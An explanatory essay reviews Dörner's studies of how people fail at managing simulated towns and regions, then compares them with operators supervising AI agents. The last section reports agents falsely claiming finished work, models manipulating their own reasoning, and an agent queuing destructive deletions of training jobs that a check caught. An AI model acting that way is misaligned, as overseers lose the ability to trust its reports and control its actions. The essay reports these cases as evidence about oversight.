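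Anthropic kept investigating after it had fixed the two faults. On September 12 it found that the newer one had also affected another model, Opus 3. The same day it announced that it had identified the root causes and taken a separate measure against each. It saw no remaining problems but kept monitoring, and on September 17 it closed the incident and published a technical post-mortem covering three faults. It was right to treat the causes separately and to keep monitoring after the repairs, because any cause it had missed should have continued to produce bad answers.

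That test is weaker when each fault affects few requests. Suppose that 20 answers in every 1,000 are bad for ordinary reasons, one fault spoils another 3, and a second fault spoils 2. Repairing the first fault reduces the total from 25 to 22. Someone who believed in a single cause would expect it to fall to 20, and might conclude that the repair had failed. The fall would also be hard to detect. Samples of 10,000 answers before and after the repair would contain, on average, about 250 and 220 bad ones, and chance alone produces a difference that large about one time in six.

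The psychologist Klayman points out that when a hypothesis is only about probabilities, no one test is logically decisive. A larger sample of 100,000 answers from each period would make the difference in this example clear. A more efficient test is to send the same 10,000 requests through both the faulty and the repaired software and read the answers that differ. Some will differ by chance, because language models rarely give exactly the same answer twice. But an investigator may notice that the bad ones share a feature that the totals cannot show.

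## Why people fall into these patterns

A team that never checks its campaign may be too busy to look, may be afraid of what it would find, or may never have planned to look. The main explanations of the failure patterns differ in the same way, and they make different predictions:

- *Limited capacity.* People can take in only a little new information at a time, so they lose track of a large or fast-changing system. They should do worse as the system grows or speeds up, and better with notes, graphs and more time.
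- *Protecting the feeling of competence.* People do whatever makes them feel able to cope, whether or not it helps the town. They should make more mistakes as their confidence falls and fewer when it recovers, even if they have learned nothing new about the system.
- *Poor strategy from the start.* Some people go about the task badly before anything has gone wrong. Their mistakes should show in their earliest decisions, and instructions on how to proceed should reduce them.

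All three explanations can apply to one person. A mayor with a poor strategy may fail, lose confidence and then be too agitated to follow what is happening. But each explanation calls for a different remedy: a better display of the figures, an early success, or training.

### Too much new information

People can store a great deal in long-term memory, but their short-term memory is slow and small, and a fast-changing system keeps supplying new information. Dörner opened his 1983 lecture by comparing human thinking to the antlers of an extinct giant deer, which were a powerful weapon but, at three metres wide, caught in the brambles. He wondered whether thinking was becoming just as unsuited to the complicated world that people had built with it.

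Experiments support part of this. Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviewed 33 studies published between 1978 and 1997. People performed worse when there were delays between a decision and its effect in all but one of the studies that tested such delays. Feedback that magnified small mistakes also worsened performance. Cognitive style, meaning how a person prefers to think and learn, made hardly any difference. This fits the capacity explanation, because everybody's short-term memory is small.

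Other results in the review fit this explanation less well. People who are short of capacity should slow down when a task gets harder, if they can. In one experiment, they did not take correspondingly more time as the feedback grew stronger, so they may not have noticed the task had changed. In another, people did take longer when there were delays. A study of a simulated welfare administration found that people performed somewhat worse with extra variables but better with links between the parts of the system. Hsiao and Richardson point out that some links stabilise a system, which limits the damage from a bad decision. The number of things to keep track of is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a system is to manage.

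A limit that everyone shares also can't explain why some mayors did well in Lohhausen and others did badly. Dörner did not think intelligence made the difference, so he looked for another explanation.

### How intentions compete

A mayor of Lohhausen had to repair the pool, find apprenticeships, lease out the town's flats and build new ones, but could think about only one of these at a time. People sometimes plan the order of such tasks, but they often trust that the right one will occur to them in time, the way someone remembers at a quarter to six to buy bread. Dörner wanted to explain why a particular task comes to mind.

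He supposed that people store each intention with six pieces of information: the present state of the problem, the goal, the time needed, the deadline, the importance, and their estimated efficacy, which is their own estimate of how likely they are to succeed. From these comes a *selection pressure*, and the intention with the greatest pressure takes control. The pressure at time t is the smaller of two quantities:

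w / (1 + exp(−a(t − T)))  and  w / (1 + exp(−b(T − t)))

Here w is the importance, T is the deadline, and exp(x) is 2.718 raised to the power x. The first quantity rises in an S-shaped curve as the deadline approaches, and the second falls in an S-shaped curve after the deadline. The numbers a and b, which both depend on estimated efficacy, set how steep the rise and fall are.

The invented example below compares an important job (w = 10, a = b = 1) with a minor one (w = 4, a = b = 0.2). Both are due on day 10.

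| Day | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure of the important job | 0.07 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Pressure of the minor job | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The minor job has the greater pressure on days 5, 8 and 12, although the important job matters two and a half times as much. This person works on the important job only from day 9 to day 11. The steepness of the curves can therefore determine what someone works on, even when they think something else matters more. The theory relies heavily on estimated efficacy, but Dörner did not say exactly how it sets a and b, which is a serious gap.

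The formula also does not quite match Dörner's description. As printed, the pressure always peaks at the deadline, where it equals half the importance. But Dörner told his audience that it peaks a little before the last moment when the person could start and still finish on time. For a job that takes three days and is due on day 10, that would be shortly before day 7. Subtracting the time needed from the deadline would bring the formula close to this, and one of his diagrams marks that earlier point. Dörner said he was leaving out some of the mathematics, so the printed formula is probably a simplification.

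### From low confidence to jumping and getting stuck

The pressure also changes while a person is working. If the work goes as expected, the pressure stays at its maximum and drops to zero when the job is done. Setbacks reduce it, and the person may then switch to another intention.

Suppose housing has a pressure of 5, schools 4 and the pool 3.5, and a mayor works on whichever problem has the highest pressure. For a confident mayor, each setback lowers the pressure of the current problem by 10 percent. After two setbacks housing is still at 4.05, so she keeps working on it. For an unsure mayor, each setback lowers the pressure by 40 percent. One setback reduces housing to 3, so he turns to the schools. A setback there reduces schools to 2.4, so he turns to the pool. So far, his switching from one problem to the next is vagabonding.

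At the pool, the first tiles go in without trouble. The pool's pressure stays at 3.5, above the other two, so he is now encapsulated and will stay there as long as he can find small jobs that go well. In this example the same low confidence produces both patterns, and which one appears depends on whether the next task succeeds. Dörner reported that changing estimated efficacy alone switched his model between a calm, sensible course and one that either jumped about or got stuck in details, though he did not say what determines which of those two problems occurs.

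Dörner traced the difference in confidence to the ability to think in analogies. People who have this ability are rarely at a loss, so their estimate of their chances of success hardly changes, while others soon feel helpless. He argued that the ability depends on having many concrete memories linked by abstract ideas. The theory therefore begins with a difference in how people think and is not purely about feelings.

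Dörner reported that good and poor participants differed in self-confidence. But participants whose towns are failing have good reason to lose confidence, so failure could have caused the difference. Dörner also said that a computer running the model behaved as if it were a person, and that nobody had yet tested whether it could predict what a particular person would do.

The model also makes high confidence look better than it is, because a mayor whose confidence never fell would carry on with a plan that could not work. Dörner and Güss later included overconfidence among their 24 errors. They also interpreted Plato's warning against rashness and fear as a warning against overestimating or underestimating the chance of success, which implies that an accurate estimate is better than a high one.

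### The emergency reaction

What happens to people's thinking when they feel helpless? Dörner called the answer an emergency reaction, and assumed that its relative frequency depends on estimated efficacy (ef):

p = 1 − ef

Someone who puts their chance of success at 80 percent would have a 20 percent chance of reacting this way, and someone who puts it at 30 percent would have a 70 percent chance.

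In this reaction, people cut planning to the minimum and take the first option that looks usable. They fall back on familiar methods, stop coordinating their measures, and stop revising beliefs that experience contradicts. They also become readier to attack, flee or give up, responses that fit almost any situation. Dörner expected people to attack while they still saw a fair chance of success, and to flee or give up as that chance shrank.

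For example, some of Dörner's participants dismissed large numbers of workers as a punishment for falling output. One responded to news of a famine by saying that the inhabitants would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. Others developed headaches, wanted to discuss the purpose of the experiment instead of their problems, or "delegated" what they could not solve to somebody else. Dörner and Funke later added that people in this state take more risks and break more rules.

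If this is right, a setback lowers confidence, lower confidence leads to hastier decisions, and hasty decisions lead to more setbacks. Early bad luck could then ruin a mayor who started out as able as the others.

The formula makes more sense as the claim that emergency reactions become more common as people see less chance of success. It is hard to take literally because it ignores what is at stake. Someone who buys a lottery ticket, for example, sees almost no chance of winning and stays calm. The formula also treats the reaction as all or nothing, although people can become a little hasty.

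### Three needs and 24 errors

Dörner and Güss gave the feeling of competence an even larger role in 2022. They drew on PSI theory, Dörner's computer model of how motives, emotions and thinking interact. It pictures three needs as tanks:

- *Affiliation* rises with smiles and approval and falls with disapproval.
- *Certainty* rises when a prediction comes true and falls when something unexpected happens.
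- *Competence* rises with success of any kind and falls with failure. Gains and losses in the other two tanks affect it as well.

When the competence tank runs low, a person becomes aroused and ready to act. They think quickly and superficially, neglecting side effects and long-term consequences. They also look for ways to refill the tank, such as acting for the sake of acting, retreating into a manageable task or ignoring unwelcome news. These bring immediate relief, which is why Dörner and Güss write that the errors are not really errors but have a purpose. This would also explain why people repeat them, since the damage comes later.

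Their table of the 24 errors gives a cause for each:

| Cause given | Number of errors |
|---|---|
| Competence | 14 |
| Certainty | 4 |
| Competence and certainty | 2 |
| Affiliation | 1 |
| Certainty and affiliation | 1 |
| Time pressure | 2 |

Even by their own count, two errors came from time pressure, which is not a need. One was sending a fire engine to a patch of forest that had already burned down, and the other was hastily drilling wells in MORO.

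The main weakness is that nobody measured the needs. Dörner and Güss watched what people did, inferred a motive, and often wrote that it was "probably" or "possibly" the reason. Many of these inferences are plausible, but most have an obvious alternative. For example, they attribute the nut chocolate team's failure to notice when production had started to a wish to feel in control, but a team that has to read as many tables as CHOCO FINE provides will sometimes misread one. They also conclude that cognitive limitations are not the main cause of the errors, but they could not test this because they did not vary how much people had to take in.

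The theory also gives the same explanation for opposite actions. According to Dörner and Güss, people protect their competence by putting off decisions or making drastic ones, and by gathering too much information or never checking a result. Each explanation is plausible, but a theory that fits all four actions is hard to refute unless it predicts which one a given person will choose.

Dörner and Güss list seven tendencies through which people try to restore competence, but their text and table classify some errors differently. The text treats putting off decisions as an example of "safeguarding", or anxiously watching for surprises, while the table lists it under exploration. Failing to analyse causes is exploration in the text and a defence against unwelcome information in the table. If the theory's inventors can classify the same behaviour in two ways, other observers would probably disagree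 more.

Meck's (2013) dissertation, *Komplexitätsmanagement als Kompetenzmanagement* ("Managing complexity as managing competence"), which Dörner examined, partly tested the theory. Meck derived hypotheses from the theory, built a simulation about farmers in a river delta and gold diggers in the mountains, and compared the hypotheses with five runs. The resulting model has seven types of person, including "the driven one", "the fundamentalist" and "the drawing-board acrobat". But Meck profiled only ten participants, so most of the types can rest on no more than one or two people each. The runs show how the theory could apply to individuals, but not whether it explains them better than a rival theory would.

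### Jansson's precursors of failure

The psychologist Anders Jansson found that some of these mistakes come before the first signs of failure, so people's feeling that they are failing can't explain all of them. In his thesis, *Strategies and maladaptive behaviours in complex dynamic decision making*, he concluded that many participants started with poor strategies, which led to other harmful behaviour and to bad results. He called such behaviours precursors of failure. The list of seven typical failures that Dörner and Funke reproduce is almost certainly his, and it includes thematic vagabonding and poor control of hypotheses.

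Jansson found that participants who later did badly had received the same kind and amount of information as those who did better, so they probably did not fail because they were less well informed. He also gave participants more specific and concrete goals, and most still did not reach a satisfactory level. This casts some doubt on Dörner's view that poor mayors jumped from topic to topic because they had not worked out what they wanted, since clear goals should then have helped more.

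Instructions changed how participants understood the task. When Jansson told them to work systematically and thoroughly, the system seemed less opaque to them. Instructions to use a strategy with goals and plans made it seem somewhat less complex. Both encouraged participants to improve their mental models of the system, but these effects do not by themselves show that participants governed any better.

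Funke (1995), in *Some pathologies in the study of pathologies*, was not convinced by an article in which Jansson had made the same argument using MORO. He had four objections:

- Jansson had not defined the harmful behaviours, or "pathologies", clearly. Two of them had identical indicators but gave opposite results.
- Participants were receiving feedback all along, so what looked like a cause of failure might already be a response to it.
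- Jansson had no measure of what participants knew or believed about the system.
- His own model was linear, and so possibly an example of the faulty thinking he was studying.

The objection about definitions is the most damaging, because one set of indicators can't support two opposite findings. The objection about feedback is also strong. Two participants who each ask for ten figures about the herd receive the same kind and amount of information, but one may learn that there are 3,000 cattle and the other that there are 900, which gives the second more reason to panic. The last objection is weaker, because a simple model can still be right about what came first.

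Jansson's claim therefore remains plausible but unproven. Later training studies give it some support. Donovan, Guess and Näslund found in *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* that training made people better at running a simulated company, and that those who reflected least on their own thinking gained most. Dörner and Güss also mention an experiment in which participants did better at WINFIRE and CHOCO FINE after a brief explanation of a list of errors. If hearing about mistakes helps people avoid them, people probably make them partly because they don't know good strategy. But training may also make people feel more competent, so these results do not rule out the other explanation.

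### An experiment that could separate the explanations

PSI theory predicts that any success, even at something unrelated, fills the competence tank. People who have just solved easy puzzles should therefore make fewer mistakes in MORO than people who have struggled with hard ones. Neither of the other explanations predicts this, so testing it would help distinguish PSI theory from them.

An experiment could randomly vary three things before participants start: whether the puzzles are easy or hard, whether a sheet keeps all past figures in view, and whether participants receive instructions on how to proceed. Participants who get no instructions should read an equally long and encouraging text, so that any benefit of the instructions can't be explained by increased confidence alone.

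| What changes | Limited capacity | Protecting competence | Poor strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles instead of hard ones | Little effect | Fewer errors | Little effect |
| A sheet with all past figures | Fewer errors | Little effect | Little effect |
| Instructions on how to proceed | Little effect | Little effect | Fewer errors |

The three changes make eight combinations. With 16 people in each, or 128 in all, every comparison would have 64 people on each side, which gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Participants would rate their chance of success before each round of decisions, to show whether the puzzles had changed their confidence. The observers who count the errors should not know which combination each participant received.

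To address Funke's point about feedback, the simulation could delay the effects of all measures for the first three simulated years. During that time nobody's decisions could help or harm the Moros, so everyone who asked the same question would get the same answer. Vagabonding in those years could not be a reaction to the participant's own failure. If it also predicted who did badly later, Jansson would be right about at least that pattern.

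The answer may differ between patterns. Wounded pride isn't needed to explain overcorrection in the cold store, because anyone who overlooks the delay will overcorrect. The competence explanation is more plausible for ballistic action, and it could be tested by letting participants press a button after each measure to see its result, without spending time or money. If they had failed to check because they were too busy, most should now press the button. If they had never thought of checking, a reminder should be enough to get them to press it. But if they pressed it mainly after measures they were sure of and avoided it after those they doubted, they would be protecting themselves from bad news.

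## How well the evidence supports the catalogue

A single recording of a mayor jumping from housing to schools is enough to show that vagabonding happens. Showing that it is common requires counting the mayors who do it, and showing that it ruins towns requires comparing them with otherwise similar mayors who stay with a problem. Few people dispute Dörner's recordings, but the counts and comparisons are open to several objections.

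### Twelve advisers in Tanaland

Dörner and Reither had only 12 advisers and, more seriously, no comparison group. If, for example, 11 of the 12 ruined the region, the share of similar students who would do the same could be anywhere from about 62 percent to nearly 100 percent, so most would still fail.

A more serious weakness is that almost everybody failed, so there were hardly any successful advisers to compare the others with. The advisers may have failed because they ignored side effects, or the program may have been so difficult that careful advisers would have failed too.

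Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, suggests running a simulation with nobody in charge to see what would have happened anyway. Tanaland was stable at the start, so such a run would probably confirm that the advisers' measures caused most of the damage, but it would not show which of their habits were responsible.

### Comparing the best mayors with the worst

Lohhausen had both good and bad mayors, but comparing only the best with the worst makes the differences between them look bigger. Suppose a habit, such as asking "why" questions, has a correlation of 0.3 with success, and so accounts for 9 percent of the variance in success. The best 24 mayors would then differ from the worst 24 by about half a standard deviation in this habit. For the best 12 and the worst 12, the difference would be about three quarters of a standard deviation, even though the correlation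 is the same.

Dörner's team also counted many kinds of behaviour. Comparing two groups on 40 measures unrelated to success should produce about two "significant" differences by chance, so findings of this kind need testing on new people. For example, Buchner reports that people who did badly in simulations seemed to use more dogmatic words, such as "always" and "must", but a later study did not replicate this.

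A mayor's performance is also hard to judge. In a small system of equations, a researcher can calculate the best decision at every step, but nobody could do this for Lohhausen. The goal was also vague. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, point out that an objective score may not match the goal a participant chose. A mayor who spends the town's savings on housing may be doing what he intended and still score low on capital.

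However, the choice of score matters little for the worst mayors, because a town without money, jobs or homes has failed by any standard. It matters much more for mayors in the middle, whose ranking may change if the score gives employment more weight than capital.

Another objection is that participants in Lohhausen, who played the mayor, dealt with the town through an experimenter. Confident people may find it easier to keep questioning a stranger, and Buchner suggests that this could be why confidence was associated with success. CHOCO FINE and WINFIRE avoid the problem when participants enter their decisions themselves, which also lets the computer keep a complete record.

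Dörner's team measured self-confidence only after the mayors had finished. Funke showed why this timing matters with a related questionnaire on how far people felt in control of their own thinking. Scores correlated much more strongly with success when people answered after a simulation than before it, probably because the later answers reflected how the simulation had gone. On another questionnaire, people's confidence that they could cope with new situations correlated with success in MORO but not in the cold store.

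These results weaken the catalogue less than they weaken Dörner's explanation for it, which depends on how people estimate their own chances of success. The catalogue's term "vagabonding" still describes a mayor who keeps dropping unfinished problems, whether or not low confidence is the reason.

### The experiment inside Lohhausen

In Lohhausen's training experiment, one group of mayors learned general strategies, another received practical tips, and a third got no training. The trained mayors found the sessions helpful, but according to Funke, they governed no better than the untrained ones.

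If the groups were equal in size, each had 16 mayors. A comparison of that size has only about a 28 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and nearly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation. So the training probably didn't help much, but it may have helped a little.

Later experiments tested whether people perform better when they stop to think about how they work, one of the habits that distinguished the good mayors. The psychologist Wiebke Putz-Osterloh had people run TAILORSHOP, a simulated shirt factory with 24 variables, and answer questions about their past decisions and how to improve. In a second experiment, people practised asking themselves questions such as "Do I have a precise goal?" before playing the MORO simulation. Neither exercise improved performance. Good mayors may have reflected more because conditions in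 their towns left them time to do so. If so, telling a struggling mayor to reflect would not help much.

Dörner thought that such experiments were the wrong tool. He illustrated this with a story about green turtles from outer space that ride through pipes in little shuttles and polish off the dust. Scientists put the turtles in a box and find that the colour of a light explains 15 percent of the variation in their behaviour and that their earlier behaviour explains another 11 percent, but a scientist's child who has played with the turtles for a long time understands them far better.

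Funke replied that the story is a satire of one way of analysing data, and that experimenters can use others. Both are partly right. The child has probably noticed that the turtles stop at a red light, which averages could easily hide. But to be sure that the light is the reason, the child would have to do an experiment, switching the light on and off and watching what the turtles do.

### Does intelligence help after all?

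Dörner found no link between intelligence and success, and early studies with other simulations also found correlations near zero between performance and scores on standard intelligence tests, such as Raven's matrices, in which people complete abstract patterns. If these findings are right, intelligence does not protect people against the failure patterns.

Hidden information was one early explanation. Putz-Osterloh and Gerd Lüer gave one group a diagram of nearly all the links in TAILORSHOP and another group no diagram. The group with the diagram did better, and only its results correlated with intelligence, though the correlation was small. *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* (Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell, 2017) cites a later experiment with a similar result. Reasoning ability was strongly linked to performance when people knew how the system worked, and only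 weakly when they did not. Presumably it is hard to reason well about a factory without knowing how its parts affect each other.

Funke, however, tested people with a wider range of intelligence than students usually have, and found that intelligence helped with or without the diagram. The students in Tanaland and similar studies may have been too alike in intelligence for its effect to show.

Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and performance is 0.5. Among students whose intelligence varies only half as much as in the general population, the correlation falls to about 0.28. If half the variation in their performance scores is also due to chance, it falls to about 0.2. With 48 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so most studies of that size would miss it.

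Chance does play a large part in a single run, and people who play the same simulation twice often get different results. The scoring can also mislead. Süß, Oberauer and Kersting found no link between intelligence and performance in TAILORSHOP when they used the usual scores, such as the factory's final assets. They then noticed that everybody was selling shirts at a loss. A manager who sells 100 shirts at a loss of 10 marks each, and later 150 at a loss of 8, has improved both sales and margin, but her total loss has grown from 1,000 to 1,200 marks. When they added up the improvements in sales and margin instead, the score did correlate with people's capacity to process information.

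The new score makes more sense than the old one, but the researchers devised it after finding that the old one did not correlate with intelligence. Researchers who try enough scores will eventually find one that does by chance, so this result needed support from other studies.

A meta-analysis by Matthias Stadler and colleagues provided it in 2015. It combined 60 samples with more than 13,000 people and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and performance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.49. Süß and Kretzschmar and Kyllonen and colleagues also report how the result varied with the kind of simulation:

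| Kind of simulation | Average correlation | Differences in performance accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Many variables, like TAILORSHOP | 0.34 | 12 percent |
| Systems of linear equations | 0.47 | 22 percent |
| Very small systems | 0.58 or 0.59 | About 34 percent |

Lohhausen belongs in the first row. If intelligence and performance have a correlation of 0.34, about 61 percent of people with above-average intelligence would also perform above average, compared with 50 percent if intelligence made no difference. Intelligence would therefore help, but about 39 percent of the more intelligent group would still perform below average.

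The very small systems give more reliable scores and depend less on what people already know, but they are poorly suited to testing for Dörner's patterns. *Complex problem solving—single ability or complex phenomenon?* (Schoppek and Fischer, 2015) describes MicroDYN, the most widely used test of this kind. Most of its systems have up to three inputs and three outputs, and in most of them the outputs do not affect one another. People have only four steps to steer each system. They therefore have little opportunity to neglect side effects or jump between problems.

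Süß and Kretzschmar looked more closely at which abilities help. In one study, 137 school students ran the shirt factory twice, and in another, 152 students ran a simulated forestry business. Reasoning, especially with numbers, was the only part of intelligence that predicted performance. Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, added nothing to the prediction. In the shirt factory, reasoning and prior knowledge seemed to help mainly through what people knew about that particular system.

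So the claim that intelligence does not matter was too strong. Researchers still disagree about whether skill at complex problems is an ability of its own. Süß and Kretzschmar think there is not enough evidence that it is, and Schoppek and Fischer see it as a collection of different skills. A result from Stefan Strohschneider favours the second view. He gave the same people MORO and an abstract system called VEKTOR, and intelligence predicted performance in both, but success in one did not predict success in the other. A person who avoids the failure patterns in one system may therefore still fall into them in another.

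### Does experience help?

The Tanaland advisers were students with no experience of development aid, so perhaps they were simply overloaded and professionals would have done better.

Franz Reither, Dörner's colleague on Tanaland, tested this with DAGU, a simulation of a region similar to what is now Burkina Faso. He compared aid professionals with postgraduates about to start their first posting. The professionals had six to eight years of experience according to Buchner, and about ten according to Funke. The beginners were more likely to ignore side effects and to think in simple chains of cause and effect. The professionals considered a wider range of measures and were more willing to make decisions from the start, but they relied on standard strategies and did not adapt when conditions changed.

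After 20 simulated years, starvation had drastically reduced the population in both groups' simulations, so lack of experience can't fully explain what happened in Tanaland. But as Funke points out, the professionals may have learned nothing useful in their years abroad, or the simulation may have failed to measure what they had learned. The second possibility is worth taking seriously if real aid workers rarely cause famines.

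In other comparisons, people with training or experience in economics or business did better. Putz-Osterloh had seven economics lecturers and professors and 30 students run TAILORSHOP, the shirt factory, and then MORO. The economists learned more about both systems and described better strategies, but their advantage in results was greater in TAILORSHOP, where they could use what they knew. They considered profits and wages together, which the students did not. In a second study, 24 graduate students of business did better than 28 students of other subjects in both simulations, although their strategies seemed no better. Harald Schaub and Strohschneider found that managers explored MORO more thoroughly than students, acted more cautiously and got better results on average. But the managers were about 25 years older, so general life experience may have helped them as much as management experience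 did.

Prior knowledge can also hinder learning. Jens Beckmann presented a small system to people either as a machine with dials or as a cherry tree that needed water, light and warmth, using the same equations for both. People learned how the machine worked but nothing about the tree, probably because they thought they already knew how trees grow. Reither's professionals may have had the same difficulty when their standard strategies stopped working.

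Experience generally seems to help people who know the kind of system they are managing, and to make neglect of side effects less common. But the managers whom Dörner and Güss watched still made plenty of these mistakes.

### Ten minutes of warning

If the catalogue describes mistakes that matter, warning people about them should help. Hermida and Güss tested this with students at the University of North Florida in *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training*. They listed 16 of the 24 errors in the 2022 catalogue on two pages, leaving out those that occur only in groups. An experimenter went through the list with half the participants for about ten minutes before they played, and the others saw it only afterwards.

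| Average result | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| CHOCO FINE: capital after 12 months (76 people) | $1,270,133 | $962,159 |
| CHOCO FINE: errors people thought they had made | 4.95 | 6.15 |
| WINFIRE: area saved, median (99 people) | 97.4 percent | 84.1 percent |
| WINFIRE: errors people thought they had made | 4.58 | 5.12 |

The gain was clear in WINFIRE but less certain in CHOCO FINE, where chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 percent of the time. The CHOCO FINE figures also leave out five people who lost more than about $1.8 million. Removing extreme values makes an average more stable, but these five had failed in the way the catalogue is supposed to explain, and three of them had received the training.

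It is less clear why the training worked. People who received it in CHOCO FINE reported fewer errors, but they might have been reluctant to admit mistakes they had just been warned about. The computer's records showed no difference between the two groups in how long they explored, how often they changed course or how active they were. In WINFIRE, the trained group switched between kinds of command more often during the first minute, and people who switched more tended to save more forest.

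Hermida and Güss also report that the training made people in WINFIRE less hesitant. But on the measure they designed, a high score meant giving either far too few commands or far too many, and the trained group's average score was five times the other group's. The trained participants may well have been less hesitant, but by this measure they also strayed further from a normal level of activity.

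The untrained group did nothing in place of the ten-minute training, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention. A better comparison would give that group ten minutes of general advice on doing well. Practice alone may not be enough. In an earlier study, students who spent up to seven hours on five simulations were better than untrained students at figuring out how a sixth one worked, but no better at controlling it. Hermida and Güss suspect those students needed feedback or instruction about possible errors.

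This training is the most encouraging evidence that the catalogue is useful, but it tested all 16 warnings together, so it can't show which ones helped. None of them was specifically about thematic vagabonding.

### A verdict on each pattern

Some patterns have stronger support than others. The table calls a pattern "measured" if researchers have compared behaviour with a known standard or varied its conditions in an experiment. A pattern is "repeatedly observed" if it appears in several studies or simulations without reliable counts, and "mainly anecdotal" if the evidence is mostly single cases.

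| Pattern | Grade | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Overcorrection | Measured | Good evidence from large systems such as Lohhausen |
| Neglecting side effects | Repeatedly observed | How often people do it |
| Ballistic action | Mainly anecdotal | A count of measures that nobody checked |
| Thematic vagabonding | Repeatedly observed | A measure that excludes sensible switching |
| Encapsulation | Mainly anecdotal | Proof that people neglected something more important |
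| Failing to form and test hypotheses | Repeatedly observed | Proof that better hypotheses improve results |

The 2022 catalogue gives no frequencies, so it can't justify raising any of these grades. It lists an error the same way whether Dörner and Güss saw it once or in every session.

Overcorrection has the best support because experimenters can easily vary delays. Besides the cold store and the beer game, Funke describes an experiment in which people controlled a temperature for 1,200 steps. They did worse with longer delays, and telling them about the delay in advance did not help, although they eventually learned to cope even with a long one. In another experiment, people fought simulated fires in quiet or with stressful noise. The noise did not change how often they succeeded or how many errors they made, but people who heard it were more likely to use the wrong amount of force and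 to react to events as they came.

Neglect of side effects appeared in Tanaland, in MORO and among Reither's beginners, so it deserves its grade even though it fits poorly into Dörner's later theory. Buchner notes that a 1988 model by Dörner's group explained some typical errors but not this one, which the group had earlier treated as basic. Ballistic action gets a lower grade because its main example is one team's campaign to change eating habits.

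Thematic vagabonding is better supported than encapsulation. Dörner measured switching, though crudely, and Jansson later included vagabonding in a list of typical failures. Encapsulation has no measure of its own. The WINFIRE commander who stayed with one fire is a convincing case, but nobody has counted how many others did the same.

Weak hypotheses appear in Lohhausen, MORO and CHOCO FINE, but it is less certain that they do harm. Regina Vollmeyer and Keith Holyoak found that people who explored a system methodically understood it better but controlled it no better. Their system was small enough for people to control without understanding it well, which would be harder in Lohhausen.

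## Which patterns recur when people run AI operations

Running a chatbot, a training run or a group of coding agents is rather like being mayor of Lohhausen. The operator can change the system's instructions, retrain it, restrict what it may do or switch it off, and then has to deal with the consequences. How many of Dörner's patterns operators repeat depends on how similar the two jobs are.

### The mayor's job and the operator's

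Neither the mayor in Lohhausen nor a developer running AI agents can see everything that matters. The mayor found out how many school leavers had no training place only by asking. RISE, a Swedish research institute, points out that developers who run several agents in separate windows often don't know how far each has got, or how a decision in one window affects the work in another.

In both jobs, a measure also has effects beyond its target. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), computing power for Astra-class work fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers apparently moved much of their work to other models, whose use of computing power rose by 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of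 the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The shift does no harm if the goal is to keep Astra secure, but it would undermine an attempt to slow research down.

The goals are similarly vague. An operator told to "be helpful and safe" has as much to work out as a mayor told to "make the town prosper", and agents have not taken over this part of the job. At OpenAI, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote in August.

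The other shared difficulty is that problems appear late. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. Each change may have worked when the agent made it, as the wells in MORO did at first.

But operators also have tools and help that the mayors lacked:

| What an operator usually has | What a mayor had | Where it stops helping |
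|---|---|---|
| Logs of what the system did | Notes and the experimenter's answers | Somebody has to read them |
| Release to a few users first | No second town to try a measure on | A short trial misses slow effects |
| Rollback to an earlier version | No return to an earlier month | It can't unsend an email |
| Tests that anyone can repeat | A single run of ten years | They cover only what somebody thought of |
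| A team | Nobody else in charge | Colleagues may share a wrong assumption |
| Specialist knowledge | Little or no experience | New models can surprise specialists |

Rollback is probably the most valuable of these, because people can undo most of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

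### What agents add

Agents do far more work than anyone can follow. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October 2026. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day reading the agents' work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it.

They can also do a lot of damage in one step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session at the company in which Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check caught the commands before they ran.

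AI agents report on their own work, and their reports may be wrong. In Lohhausen, by contrast, when a mayor asked about apprentices, the experimenter looked up the figure in the program. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41 percent of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished a job when parts of it were missing or broken. Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to check. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this in September 2026, and one reason he gave was that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

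A model may also change in response to how people measure it, as Google's model did when a penalty accidentally acted on its written reasoning. In Lohhausen, by contrast, the mayor's questions about the watch factory did not affect how many watches it made.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 study analyzed usage records from Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. The share was above 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

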